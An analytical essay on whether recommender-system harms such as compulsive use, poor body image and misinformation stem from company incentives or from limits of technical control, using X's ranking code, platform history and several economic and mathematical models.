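# Why Recommender Systems Cause Harm: Company Incentives and the Limits of Technical Control

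## How feeds are ranked, and two explanations for their harms

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Amazon launched the first widely known large one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique later, in the 2010s, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They needed a way to choose which posts users would see. By 2016, just before Instagram began to rank its feed, its users were missing 70% of the posts in it. Showing the newest posts first is one of several ways to choose the other 30%.

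Most large platforms rank feeds by predicted engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Critics blame the resulting feeds for compulsive use, poor body image and the spread of misinformation, but they disagree about the cause. Some hold that companies choose designs that make money and could choose otherwise, while others hold that nobody knows how to specify, measure and steer what these systems do. If companies could do better and decline to, then fines, lawsuits and different business models should reduce the harm. If they lack the means, even well-intentioned companies would still cause some of it, and outside pressure would mostly lead to symbolic changes.

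### From candidate posts to a finished feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to study because it has published much of its ranking code, first in 2023 and far more fully in August 2026, with further releases into December. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code, but the code is detailed enough to show how the parts of the ranking system fit together.

Ranking begins with a search for candidate posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of X's recommender from the feed back to its inputs. Each time a user opens the "For You" page, the system gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from about 35 other sources. Engineers decide which sources to switch on and how many posts each may contribute. Learned models of users' interests find many of the posts.

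In the next step, prediction, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this particular user will like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The 2025 code covers 15 such responses. Narayanan summarizes the logic as predicting from how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. Engineers choose which responses to predict but specify almost nothing about what makes a post good. In its notes on the May 2026 version, X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which learns from each user's history.

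The system then combines the predictions into a ranking score, a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight X gives that response. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the machine's task of forecasting the probabilities from the platform's human judgment about how much each response is worth.

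Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the ranking weights that X released in August. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while muting the author counts −58.8 and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of other people who have taken it. X had to add a correction the next day because some readers had concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would barely affect the ranking.

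These numbers change often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's informal reading of the code releases, lists the weight on "not interested" as −43.2 in August 2026, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 by early December. The first two increases in magnitude are exactly 10% each, which looks a lot like someone adjusting the weight by hand.

Filtering and reordering follow more explicit rules. X drops duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked, mostly before it scores anything. After scoring, it multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It halves the score of each further post by the same author, down to a floor of one quarter, and shuffles the order so that neighbouring posts differ. It also lifts some posts by little-known authors to around the fifteenth position.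 People wrote all of these rules, although some act on the output of a classifier, a model that assigns posts to categories such as spam or violent content. The 2025 release included rules that rely on such categories, but Bekavac and Mayer found that it nowhere defined what its language model, Grok, counted as "spam" or "low quality".

Finally, the user reacts, and the reactions become training data for later predictions. This creates a feedback loop, because recommendations also change how users behave. Engineers still decide what goes into this automatic learning. For instance, X uses a negative reaction in ranking only if the user saw the post in their home feed, so that a group cannot bury a post by sharing a link to it and reporting it together.

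Adding the predictions up is itself a human choice, though an easy one to overlook. In a sum, enough likes can always make up for missing replies. Li and Gao suspected that this helps unreliable sources. In their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with a low-credibility post and 46.4% for a high-credibility post with the same total. They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation and tried different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable sources, and sometimes widened it. Holding a post back until its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold narrowed the gap without reducing engagement. Because the users were simulated, this suggests what might happen on X but doesn't establish it. If the result held on the real platform, it would count against the view that money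 explains everything, because X would have been passing up an improvement that didn't reduce engagement.

### Two posts, three results

Suppose a platform predicts only whether a user will comment on a post and whether the user would rate it worthwhile if asked. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a comment and a 0.20 chance of a worthwhile rating. Post B has chances of 0.04 and 0.60.

| Weight on comment | Weight on worthwhile | Predicted worth of B | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
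|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.0 | A |
| 10 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.6 | B |
| 10 | 2 | 0.30 (wrong) | 1.4 | 1.0 | A |

With weights of 10 and 1, A scores 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.20 = 1.2, and B scores 10 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.60 = 1.0. The predictions are correct, so A wins only because of the weights. B would overtake A if the company raised the weight on worthwhile ratings above 1.5, so keeping it at 1 is the company's choice. In the bottom row, the company has chosen weights that should favour B, but the model predicts a 0.30 chance that B will be rated worthwhile when the true value is 0.60.

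Someone scrolling the feed sees A on top in both cases. This is the basic difficulty in inferring a bad motive from a bad feed.

The company could also compensate for the model's error by giving more weight to estimated worth. If the model still put B's worth at 0.30, a weight above 6 would move B back in front. But that weight applies to every post, including those whose worth the model overestimates, so correcting B's position would make other rankings worse.

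Models predict worth badly partly because every comment leaves a record, while opinions seldom do. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches, even though the site also had thumbs and surveys, because records of watching were orders of magnitude more plentiful. A company could pay for more surveys, so a failure of prediction may result from a budget decision. This makes the two explanations harder to separate in practice than in the table.

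### Defining the harms and the explanations

Compulsive use here means problematic use, which a person struggles to limit and which interferes with sleep, work, school or relationships. Long use alone doesn't qualify, since someone may watch videos for two hours a day, enjoy them and stop without trouble.

Poor body image is dissatisfaction with one's own appearance. Critics say recommender systems show idealised bodies or dieting advice to the people such content hurts, and show them more of it than they would otherwise see.

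Misinformation is false or misleading content, and the harm at issue is that ranking shows it to more people than another reasonable ordering would. Researchers have no agreed way to classify single claims, as Li and Gao acknowledge, so they grade the websites that posts link to. This method is workable, but it can misclassify a careful site's errors and a disreputable site's accurate claims.

According to the incentive explanation, a harm occurs because the company gains from the design and declines a feasible alternative. Showing that a company profits from a harm is therefore not enough, since the company may not know how to prevent it. If this explanation is right, there should be staff who knew of a working fix and managers who rejected it because of its cost.

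According to the control explanation, a harm occurs because the company cannot specify, measure or predict well enough to prevent it. If this is right, sincere attempts to prevent problems should often fail or backfire, even when the problem costs the company money. Operators that gain nothing from engagement should also struggle.

The three harms may have different explanations. A company might know how to interrupt late-night scrolling but have little idea how to recognise a false claim an hour after somebody posts it.

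### Where control can fail

**Specifying the goal.** A company has to tell the system what to aim for, and "less harm" is too vague. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a rule against false news doesn't determine which true news to show. In its hardest example, a system can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos harm such people. Better engineering won't settle whether the system should refuse to show the videos when the user asks for them, because respect for people's choices conflicts with concern for their welfare.

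Even when a company has a clear goal, it needs something observable to measure progress. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what it wants. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of how optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the underlying goal. For example, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012. This filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, so YouTube switched to ranking by expected watch time.

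Narayanan considers four reasons a person might quit an app, each harder to measure than the last. If the recommendations are dull, the company can see it in the engagement data at once. If they are gripping but leave the person feeling bad after a couple of hours, the company can detect that with an A/B test, in which it changes the feed for a random group of users and compares how many come back. If the person decides after six months that the app has done nothing for them, the cause could be any of countless changes, and few tests run that long. Facebook did run a year-long test of notifications, and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over the year. Finally, the person may quit because the app seems bad for democracy. No A/B test can measure that damage, because the comparison group lives in the same democracy.

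The three harms fall at different points along this range. Someone who can't stop scrolling may produce nearly the same logs as someone who is enjoying the feed. Body dissatisfaction may not show up in behaviour at all. Misinformation can be even harder to detect, because a reader who believes and enjoys it has no reason to complain.

Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that most platforms recommend to them, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan argues that this is because people are hard to predict, and that recommender systems are accurate only in the aggregate. That accuracy is good enough for selling advertisements, but much less useful for identifying the few users whom a given video would hurt.

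**Foreseeing feedback loops.** A ranking change can work as designed at launch and then alter what people post and share. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score that was supposed to favour friends and family, and gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. The following year it realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high, and Narayanan suspects that the correction moved the reward to posts that start arguments, though public documents don't show whether he is right. He also simulated demotion, lowering a post's rank without removing it. Making users 10% less likely to see a post hardly changed its total reach, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold, so an engineer who tested only the smaller change would have wrongly concluded that demotion doesn't work.

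### Causes outside the ranking

Some of the harm may come from users' own behavior. People linger on an angry video and swipe past a doctor recommending a flu shot, and they would probably choose similarly at a magazine rack. Their impulses can differ from what they would choose after some thought, and a ranking trained on swipes mostly reflects what they want in the moment.

Creators also adapt to how feeds are ranked. A former social media producer at Fox News described deliberately posting divisive material because it drew comments. The ranking rewarded this, but someone still had to decide to do it. If a platform changes its ranking weights, creators will adjust to the new ones.

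The structure of social networks also makes reach unequal. Once users can reshare posts, a few posts spread very widely and most barely spread, with or without a ranking model. In a dataset that Narayanan cites, fewer than one tweet in 100,000 reaches 1,000 retweets. Twitter relied almost entirely on following and retweeting until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and a chronological feed also gives more reach to users who already have it.

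Stray and colleagues stress how hard it is to separate the effect of a recommender system from what users create, watch and share across several platforms. Narayanan goes further and thinks it is a mistake to ask whether people or algorithms cause the outcomes, because the outcomes emerge from each reacting to the other. That may well be true of the mechanism, but it leaves open whether a different ranking would have done less damage with the same people.

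### Who holds which view

The control explanation comes mainly from researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, made social media a standard example of a misspecified objective in *Human Compatible* (2019). An algorithm designed to maximise clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Nobody asked for the second result, but the objective allows it. Jonathan Stray, who works at the Berkeley centre Russell founded, similarly argues that objectives are hard to specify. His co-authors include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, who know these systems from the inside and whose employers have an interest in the problem being hard.

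In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon asked why no company had already built a recommender system that serves its users' considered wishes. They reasoned that if such a system were both valuable and cheap to build, somebody would be selling it. So either it isn't worth much, or it is very difficult to build, or the solution is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone but no single company can recoup the cost of inventing it. They favored a combination of the last two. This is partly an incentive explanation, but a milder one than most lawsuits offer, because it holds that companies have too little reason to look for a fix, not that they are withholding one. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that about 100 more people could solve much of the problem in a few years, and put the chance that their whole model was badly wrong at roughly 30%.

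The incentive explanation can also be stated in terms of alignment. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* (2022) separates direct alignment, whether a system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, whether its conduct is good for society. On this account, Twitter's recommender had no direct alignment problem. Its operator wanted engagement, which tracks advertising revenue, and got it. The damage fell on other people, as it does with pollution. But the claim that operators get what they want is weak, because companies want to keep their users for years, and short-term engagement is a doubtful guide to whether users will stay.

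Competition scholars emphasize market power. Dina Srinivasan argued in 2019 that Facebook competed on privacy while it had serious rivals and gave that up once they were gone. The same reasoning applies to feeds, since users who can't find their friends elsewhere will put up with a worse feed. State attorneys general allege that Meta designed its apps to hold young people's attention because it sells that attention. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, observe that Meta had said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, and then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced nearly all the states' attorneys general. This is decent evidence that the company could change the product, but it doesn't show whether teenagers are better off.

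Narayanan, who has since testified about these systems at trial, takes a position between the two camps. He grants that fixes reduce profits and that companies deliberately remove moments of reflection from their apps. But he thinks engineers have very little control over what their algorithms do, partly because they prefer to rely on data over their own judgment and so leave themselves few settings to adjust.

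Rohin Shah, himself an alignment researcher, questions the premise, shared by both camps, that recommender systems cause these harms. He reviewed the widely read arguments that they cause addiction and filter bubbles, and found plausible stories with little data behind them, about problems that in many cases predated the technology. Without claiming that the systems are harmless, he argues that critics are too confident and should run trials and collect statistics before deciding. Vendrov and Nixon accepted the criticism, and in October 2021 added a note to their essay that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". A year later, Stray and colleagues still described the evidence on adolescent well-being and on polarisation as mixed. Any explanation of why recommender systems cause a harm therefore also needs evidence that they cause it.

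### Two tests

Two tests can distinguish the explanations better than argument can. One is whether harm falls when incentives change but technology stays the same, and the other is whether it falls when technology improves but incentives stay the same.

A lawsuit, a new law or a different source of revenue changes a company's incentives. If the company then quickly reduces a harm with tools it already had, it could have done so earlier. In the two-post example, this is the company that raises the weight on worthwhile ratings from 1 to 2 after a regulator contacts it. A better classifier or a richer survey changes the technology. If harm falls after such a change, while the owner and the advertising business stay the same, a lack of technical means was at least part of the problem. This is the company whose weights were already 10 and 2, and whose model's prediction for post B rises from 0.30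 to 0.60.

Both answers can be yes. If both are no, the more likely causes are users, creators and networks, or the recommender system wasn't causing the harm.

Real cases are seldom this clear, because outside pressure can also lead companies to fund research. If a company responds to a lawsuit by spending three years on a new classifier, both its incentives and its technology have changed, so a later fall in harm fits either explanation. Speed helps to tell them apart, because a company that releases a fix within weeks of a court date probably already had it available. Both tests depend on measured harm, so new settings that few teenagers switch on would fail both, even if the company publicized them.

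## What economic and mathematical models predict

In some models, a company controls its product perfectly but still harms its users because doing so is profitable. In others, a company wants only to please its users but still harms them. Harm in the first kind of model therefore can't come from limited technical control, and harm in the second can't come from the company's incentives.

### Addictiveness as a business decision

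*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) assumes complete technical control. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. It can set this level, d, anywhere at no cost, and it knows how users will respond. A higher d makes the service less worth joining but makes each further minute more tempting once a user has joined. Infinite scrolling and intrusive notifications are real examples of features that do this. The service is free, and the platform's revenue grows with the attention it captures.

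One user stands for the whole population. This user sees how addictive every platform is, chooses which to join, and then divides a limited amount of attention, A, among them. With two platforms, the user's payoff is

payoff = u(a₁, d₁) + u(a₂, d₂) − C(a₁ + a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of attention the two platforms get, u is the user's benefit from each platform, and C is what the user loses by giving up other ways to spend the time.

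A monopolist gains nothing from addictive features if the user would spend all their available attention on its service without them. If the user would hold some attention back, the monopolist makes the service more addictive to capture it. When the user's total available attention is large enough, the monopolist keeps increasing addictiveness until the user would be just as well off never having joined. Competition has two opposing effects. Users can leave a bad platform for another, which restrains both companies. But each company can also take attention from the other by making its service slightly more addictive, so addictiveness never falls to zero with two or more platforms.

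The balance depends on how scarce attention is. The figures below follow from Ichihashi and Kim's illustrative functions, u(a, d) = 1 − e^(−(a − d)) and C(a) = 0.5a.

| Attention available | Number of platforms | Addictiveness | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When a user has 0.6 units of attention, adding a competitor makes the service more addictive and leaves the user worse off. With 1.0 unit, it makes the service less addictive and leaves the user better off. Ichihashi and Kim also compare competing platforms with the same platforms acting as one company. For any given amount of attention A, competition makes services more addictive if there are enough competitors and the first moments on a non-addictive service are valuable enough. Whether breaking up a large platform would make it less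 addictive therefore depends partly on whether its users have spare attention.

The model also complicates the claim that a company could choose not to use addictive features. With two platforms and 0.6 units of attention, each gets 0.3 units, the same as if neither were addictive. The two companies could therefore remove their addictive features together without losing attention, but a company that removed them while its rival kept them would lose about 12% of its attention. Ichihashi and Kim show that when addictive features also cost money to develop, competitors can sometimes raise their profits by agreeing to a limit.

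A legal cap on screen time removes a monopolist's reason to make its service addictive if the cap equals the time a user would spend on a non-addictive service. With several platforms, a cap can reduce addictiveness but can't eliminate it, because the companies still compete for the permitted hours. Users can't get the same benefit by limiting their own time individually, because one person's restraint doesn't change what the platforms build.

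Competition for attention can also change how many ads a platform shows, rather than its content. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a hypothetical rival to Instagram that switches to extremely addictive content. People start fewer sessions on the rival but stay longer in each. Instagram may respond by giving up profit to show fewer ads. This can make Instagram better for its users, and the cut in ads may be large enough that people use it more than before.

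### Charging users instead of advertisers

If the pursuit of attention causes the harm, a company funded by subscriptions should cause less harm. In a version of Ichihashi and Kim's model where platforms charge a fixed price and earn nothing from the time users spend, every platform chooses zero addictiveness.

Users aren't necessarily better off with paid platforms, however. Suppose a user has exactly 0.6 units of attention to divide and gives up nothing by spending them. With the same function u, two free and somewhat addictive platforms leave the user with a payoff of 0.41, while two paid, non-addictive ones leave 0.38. Each paid platform provides a better service, but its price equals the full value it adds to what the user could get from the other one. A free platform has to offer a better deal to keep its users, because someone who quits can spend the freed time on the other addictive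 platform, where extra minutes are especially enjoyable. This result assumes that users correctly calculate whether to quit, which is an odd assumption to make about addiction. Ichihashi and Kim say their model suits people who recognise the danger and may avoid joining for that reason.

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, view advertising less favourably. They assume that each user spends a fixed amount of time on the platform, which excludes overuse as a source of harm. In their model, the harm comes from advertisements, which mislead some people into buying things that don't suit them.

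In one example, a product suits half of all users. An ad for it makes a good impression on 70% of the people it suits and 30% of the people it doesn't. Sophisticated users know these rates. After a good impression they put the chance that the product suits them at 70%, and after a bad one at 30%, so their average estimate stays at 50%. Naive users think an ad never makes a product look good to someone it doesn't suit. After a good impression they are certain the product suits them, and after a bad one their estimate drops only to 23%, so their average estimate rises to about 62%.

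The seller profits from naive users' optimism because they buy more and the seller can raise its price, so the platform charges the seller for access to them. The seller gains nothing from advertising to sophisticated users because their average demand doesn't change. This result is exact only because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that demand falls linearly as price rises.

In the simplest version, a single platform chooses between a subscription fee and advertising. It chooses subscriptions if naive users are only slightly mistaken about ads. If they are badly mistaken, it chooses advertising and shows so many ads that sophisticated users leave. Both groups are then worse off than if the platform didn't exist, because naive users buy too much and sophisticated users still pay the higher price for the product. Subscriptions leave both groups exactly as well off as without the platform, because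 the fee equals the full value of the entertainment.

A platform is more likely to use advertising if it can also offer a paid plan, because it then keeps the sophisticated customers it would otherwise lose. Many streaming services now offer both, and ad-supported plans made up 46% of their subscriptions in 2025. Competition does not remove the problem. Two sellers of identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit, but users who have seen different ads come to prefer different products, so both sellers can keep their prices up. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a tax on digital advertising revenue can make consumers better off.

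This is a clear case of harm without a failure of control, but it concerns shopping. Extending it to feeds would require arguing that people misjudge posts the way they misjudge ads. The two models also differ on whether subscriptions leave users better off, so paid platforms could turn out to have less addictive designs than free ones without having happier users.

### A platform that only wants to please its users

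Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform with no profit motive. Its goal is to make its users as well off as possible, but it can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it to be kind, though the guest may have wanted somebody to take the bowl away.

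Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. Each post or video appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability 1 − q that the reflective side has had enough and gets nothing more from the session. Until then, each item is worth v on average. The time spent on an item would be worth W elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

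A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there, sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, the user has had enough but can't stop, sees another p/(1 − p) items and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the user's reflective side foresees this and the user never opens the app. Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and the platform tries increasingly moreish content.

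| Moreishness, p | Items seen per visit | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that takes long sessions as a sign of happy users. As the content becomes more moreish, meaning harder to stop consuming, engagement rises by half while the user's welfare falls to zero. Past that point, the user abruptly quits. The platform therefore settles on sessions of 15 items, where the user gets no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies.

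Session length can also rise because of a change that benefits the user. If p stays at 0 and q increases from 0.9 to 13/14, the user again sees 14 items, but welfare is 7 instead of 1. An A/B test that measured only session length would score both changes the same. An outsider with no financial stake would have the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plug-in that reranks posts on the user's behalf but can use only the user's past activity to do so.

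Maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. It goes wrong only when the most engaging content is more moreish than the best content, or when it holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, like a series of instructional videos that covers what one short video could. In many realistic cases, moreish content is also more enjoyable, so engagement and welfare rise together for a while before they diverge.

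A company that cared only about time spent would serve the same feed as this well-meaning one, because both would maximise session length. An observer could tell them apart only by giving both a better measure of welfare and seeing which one used it.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several such measures. A platform can ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they did. It can check whether a change that lengthens visits also reduces the number of people who visit. It can insert a suggested break, which people who are enjoying the feed will scroll past but people who merely can't stop may use to leave. The platform in this model can therefore partly overcome its ignorance. If a company runs these tests, learns that its content is moreish and still maximises session length, the limits of technical control no longer explain its behaviour.

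### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about a machine whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the machine keeps improving the stated objective indefinitely.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and the quality of engagement is harder but possible, so the designers put those two in the objective. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents as

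revenue² + quality² + diversity² + well-being² ≤ 100

Suppose the platform starts with a chronological feed that scores 1 on revenue, 1 on quality, 7 on diversity and 7 on well-being, for a total of 16. As the recommender shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But revenue and quality can still increase, so the recommender continues until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to 0. The total is then about 14, lower than the chronological feed's 16. The starting values are illustrative, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same eventual loss whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose to optimize.

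Shifting resources from an attribute the objective omits to one it includes improves the objective, as long as the omitted attribute has any resources left. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

The main theorem gives conditions under which maximising any incomplete objective will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level. This happens if, roughly, no achievable gain in other attributes could make up for an endless decline in one of them, and if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

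Real companies depart from this model by stopping to change the objective, as Facebook did when it reduced the weight on reshares. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend such changes, and show that welfare can keep rising if people revise the objective at regular intervals to reflect current conditions. That requires somebody to notice that an unmeasured attribute is declining, which may be difficult.

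The theorem also can't be used to decide between the two explanations. It applies in the same way whether a company leaves well-being out of its objective because it can't measure well-being or because no manager's bonus depends on it.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a small society in which engagement is a bad proxy because it rises when people are dissatisfied. People repeatedly play a game in which they can cooperate or cheat, and a recommender suggests new partners to those who want to drop a partner who cheats. Engagement is measured by how often people change partners. People with honest partners don't want to change, so always recommending cheats produced the most engagement, and always recommending cooperators produced the least. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally, though not always, left the society worse off than recommenders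 trained to spread cooperation. Competition between recommenders generally helped, in contrast to Ichihashi and Kim's result for scarce attention. The simulation is a toy, as Carvalho says, but it shows that the benefits of competition depend on what the recommenders are competing for.

### When creators respond to the ranking

A platform also influences which posts people make. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a place in the feed. Each one decides how much to invest in quality and how much to rely on tricks such as sensational wording. In their Twitter example, the platform doesn't distinguish the retweets that a good post earns from those that an offensive one provokes:

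engagement = quality + tricks

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

reader's utility = quality − tricks/t + α

The parameter γ is less than 1, which means that tricks take less effort than quality. The reader's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the utility a reader gets from a post that took no effort to make. The platform shows each reader the most engaging post whose utility to that reader is at least zero, because readers skip posts with negative utility.

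With a tolerance of 2 and a baseline of 1, a creator who uses 6 units of tricks has to add 2 units of quality to keep the reader, and one who uses 10 units has to add 4. The creator invests just enough in quality to compensate the reader for the tricks, so clickbait and quality increase together. This explains how a carefully researched video can have a clickbait thumbnail.

In this model, making tricks harder to produce can lower the average quality of what people read, because creators use fewer tricks and need less quality to make up for them. Readers aren't necessarily worse off, since they also put up with fewer tricks. Ranking by engagement can also serve readers worse than choosing posts at random. Under random selection, creators gain nothing from quality or tricks, so they put no effort into their posts, which are then worth α to a reader. If all readers are alike and α is positive,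 ranking by engagement never gives them more than α and usually gives them less.

The result most relevant to the two explanations is that, once creators have adjusted, a platform that ranked by quality could have more engagement than one that ranked by engagement. Ranking by engagement maximises engagement among the posts that already exist, but it also affects what creators post next. If ranking by quality did produce more engagement, a company that wanted only engagement would prefer it. The company may be unable to do this because, as Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge, quality isn't always visible in the data. When it isn't, both the readers and the company lose, and a fine would help only if it led the company to find a better measure.

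Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between tricks and quality in an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the tweets in their own feeds. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier tended to have more likes. The rank correlation between anger and likes was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are weak, and they are doubtful evidence for the model because the researchers used the number of likes as a measure of quality. Likes are a form of engagement, and the same pattern would appear if anger simply attracted them.

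### Lerman's functional misalignment

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) combines many of these ideas into one account. Functional misalignment is a mismatch between what a system optimises and what people want, need or value. The system works as its designers intended, but the signals it learns from differ systematically from what matters to people.

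On this account, quick emotional reactions are the easiest behaviour to predict because they are frequent and similar from person to person, while considered judgments are rarer and more varied. A recommender trained on behaviour therefore learns mostly about these reactions and shows people what triggers them. The feedback loop then magnifies small early differences and, across millions of users, produces results that nobody chose, such as hostility between political groups.

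Lerman applies the same reasoning to body image, which none of the formal models above covers. People tend to watch and imitate those with high status, a habit that once helped them learn useful skills. Pictures of ideal bodies hold their attention for this reason, so the recommender shows more of them, and repeated comparison makes viewers less satisfied with how they look. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health.

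The most persuasive example supporting the control explanation is MusicLab, a 2006 experiment in which people listened to songs by unknown artists. A list ranked the songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that happened to do well early moved up the list and so got more downloads. A few songs dominated, different groups of participants made different songs popular, and a song's quality predicted its success poorly. The ranking used no personalisation or advertising, and the researchers had no commercial interest in which songs became popular.

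Lerman argues that more data or more accurate predictions wouldn't solve the problem, because more records of impulsive behaviour don't reveal people's considered wishes. This is true of systems that predict engagement, but better accuracy would help a system that predicts whether people will later call a post worthwhile. Lerman also doubts that transparency is enough, because people who understand exactly how a feed influences them still react to it.

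Lerman's account has no equations and no new data. Its breadth is appealing but also a weakness, because if one mechanism explains political hatred, eating disorders and unreliable song charts, it's hard to think of a finding that would count against it. The account also leaves more room for the incentive explanation than its emphasis suggests. Lerman wants to limit optimisation itself, but also to redesign the incentives that make misaligned systems the easiest choice for any platform competing for attention.

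### From possible harm to measured harm

A model can refute a claim about what must happen by showing that a different mechanism is possible. Ichihashi and Kim's example shows that competition does not always make apps less addictive, even if the example's single user is artificial. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a harmful feed does not prove that the company is greedy.

None of these models can be used to determine how large the effects are on real platforms. In the potato-chip model, making content more moreish, from p = 0 to p = 0.8, reduced the user's welfare by four-fifths when each item was worth 1.5, but would reduce it by only a fifth if each item were worth 3. I didn't base either value on data, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate an item's value for any real platform.

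 Sizing the effect would take measurements, for instance a survey of how much longer people stay than they meant to.

Some models also represent all users as a single typical user, so they can't show harms that fall on a small minority, such as eating disorders. In other models, the direction of an effect depends on an assumption, as the effect of competition does in Ichihashi and Kim's model. Determining even the direction of such an effect on a real platform requires empirical evidence.

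### Dividing one harm between two causes

Even perfect measurements might not show whether a harm is mainly due to incentives or to lack of control, because the two may interact. When causes interact, their separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. Kleinberg and colleagues leave profit out of their model, but they note that in other markets profit-seeking and consumer psychology interact in complex ways.

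Suppose a recommender system causes 100 units of harm. Repairing only the company's incentives would reduce the harm to 40, repairing only its technical control would reduce it to 50, and repairing both would reduce it to 10. The separate reductions of 60 and 50 add up to 110, but the two repairs together remove only 90. The sum is 20 too high because it counts twice the harm that either repair would remove on its own. An example might be harm from an autoplay feature that the company would drop either if it stopped earning money from viewing time or if it could see how many people the feature drives away.

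The credit that each repair gets depends on which comes first.

| Order of repair | Reduction credited to incentives | Reduction credited to control |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives first | 60 | 30 |
| Control first | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 40 |

Whichever the company repairs first, its incentives or its control, seems to be the main cause. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over every possible order of repairs. It assigns 50 to incentives and 40 to control, leaving 10 that belongs to neither.

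With two causes, this splits the overlap of 20 equally. The equal split is a reasonable convention, not a fact about the platform, and for many purposes it gives the wrong number. For example, a court that wants to know how much harm better incentives alone would have prevented needs the figure of 60, while a regulator who has already corrected the incentives and is deciding whether to pay for better measurement needs the figure of 30.

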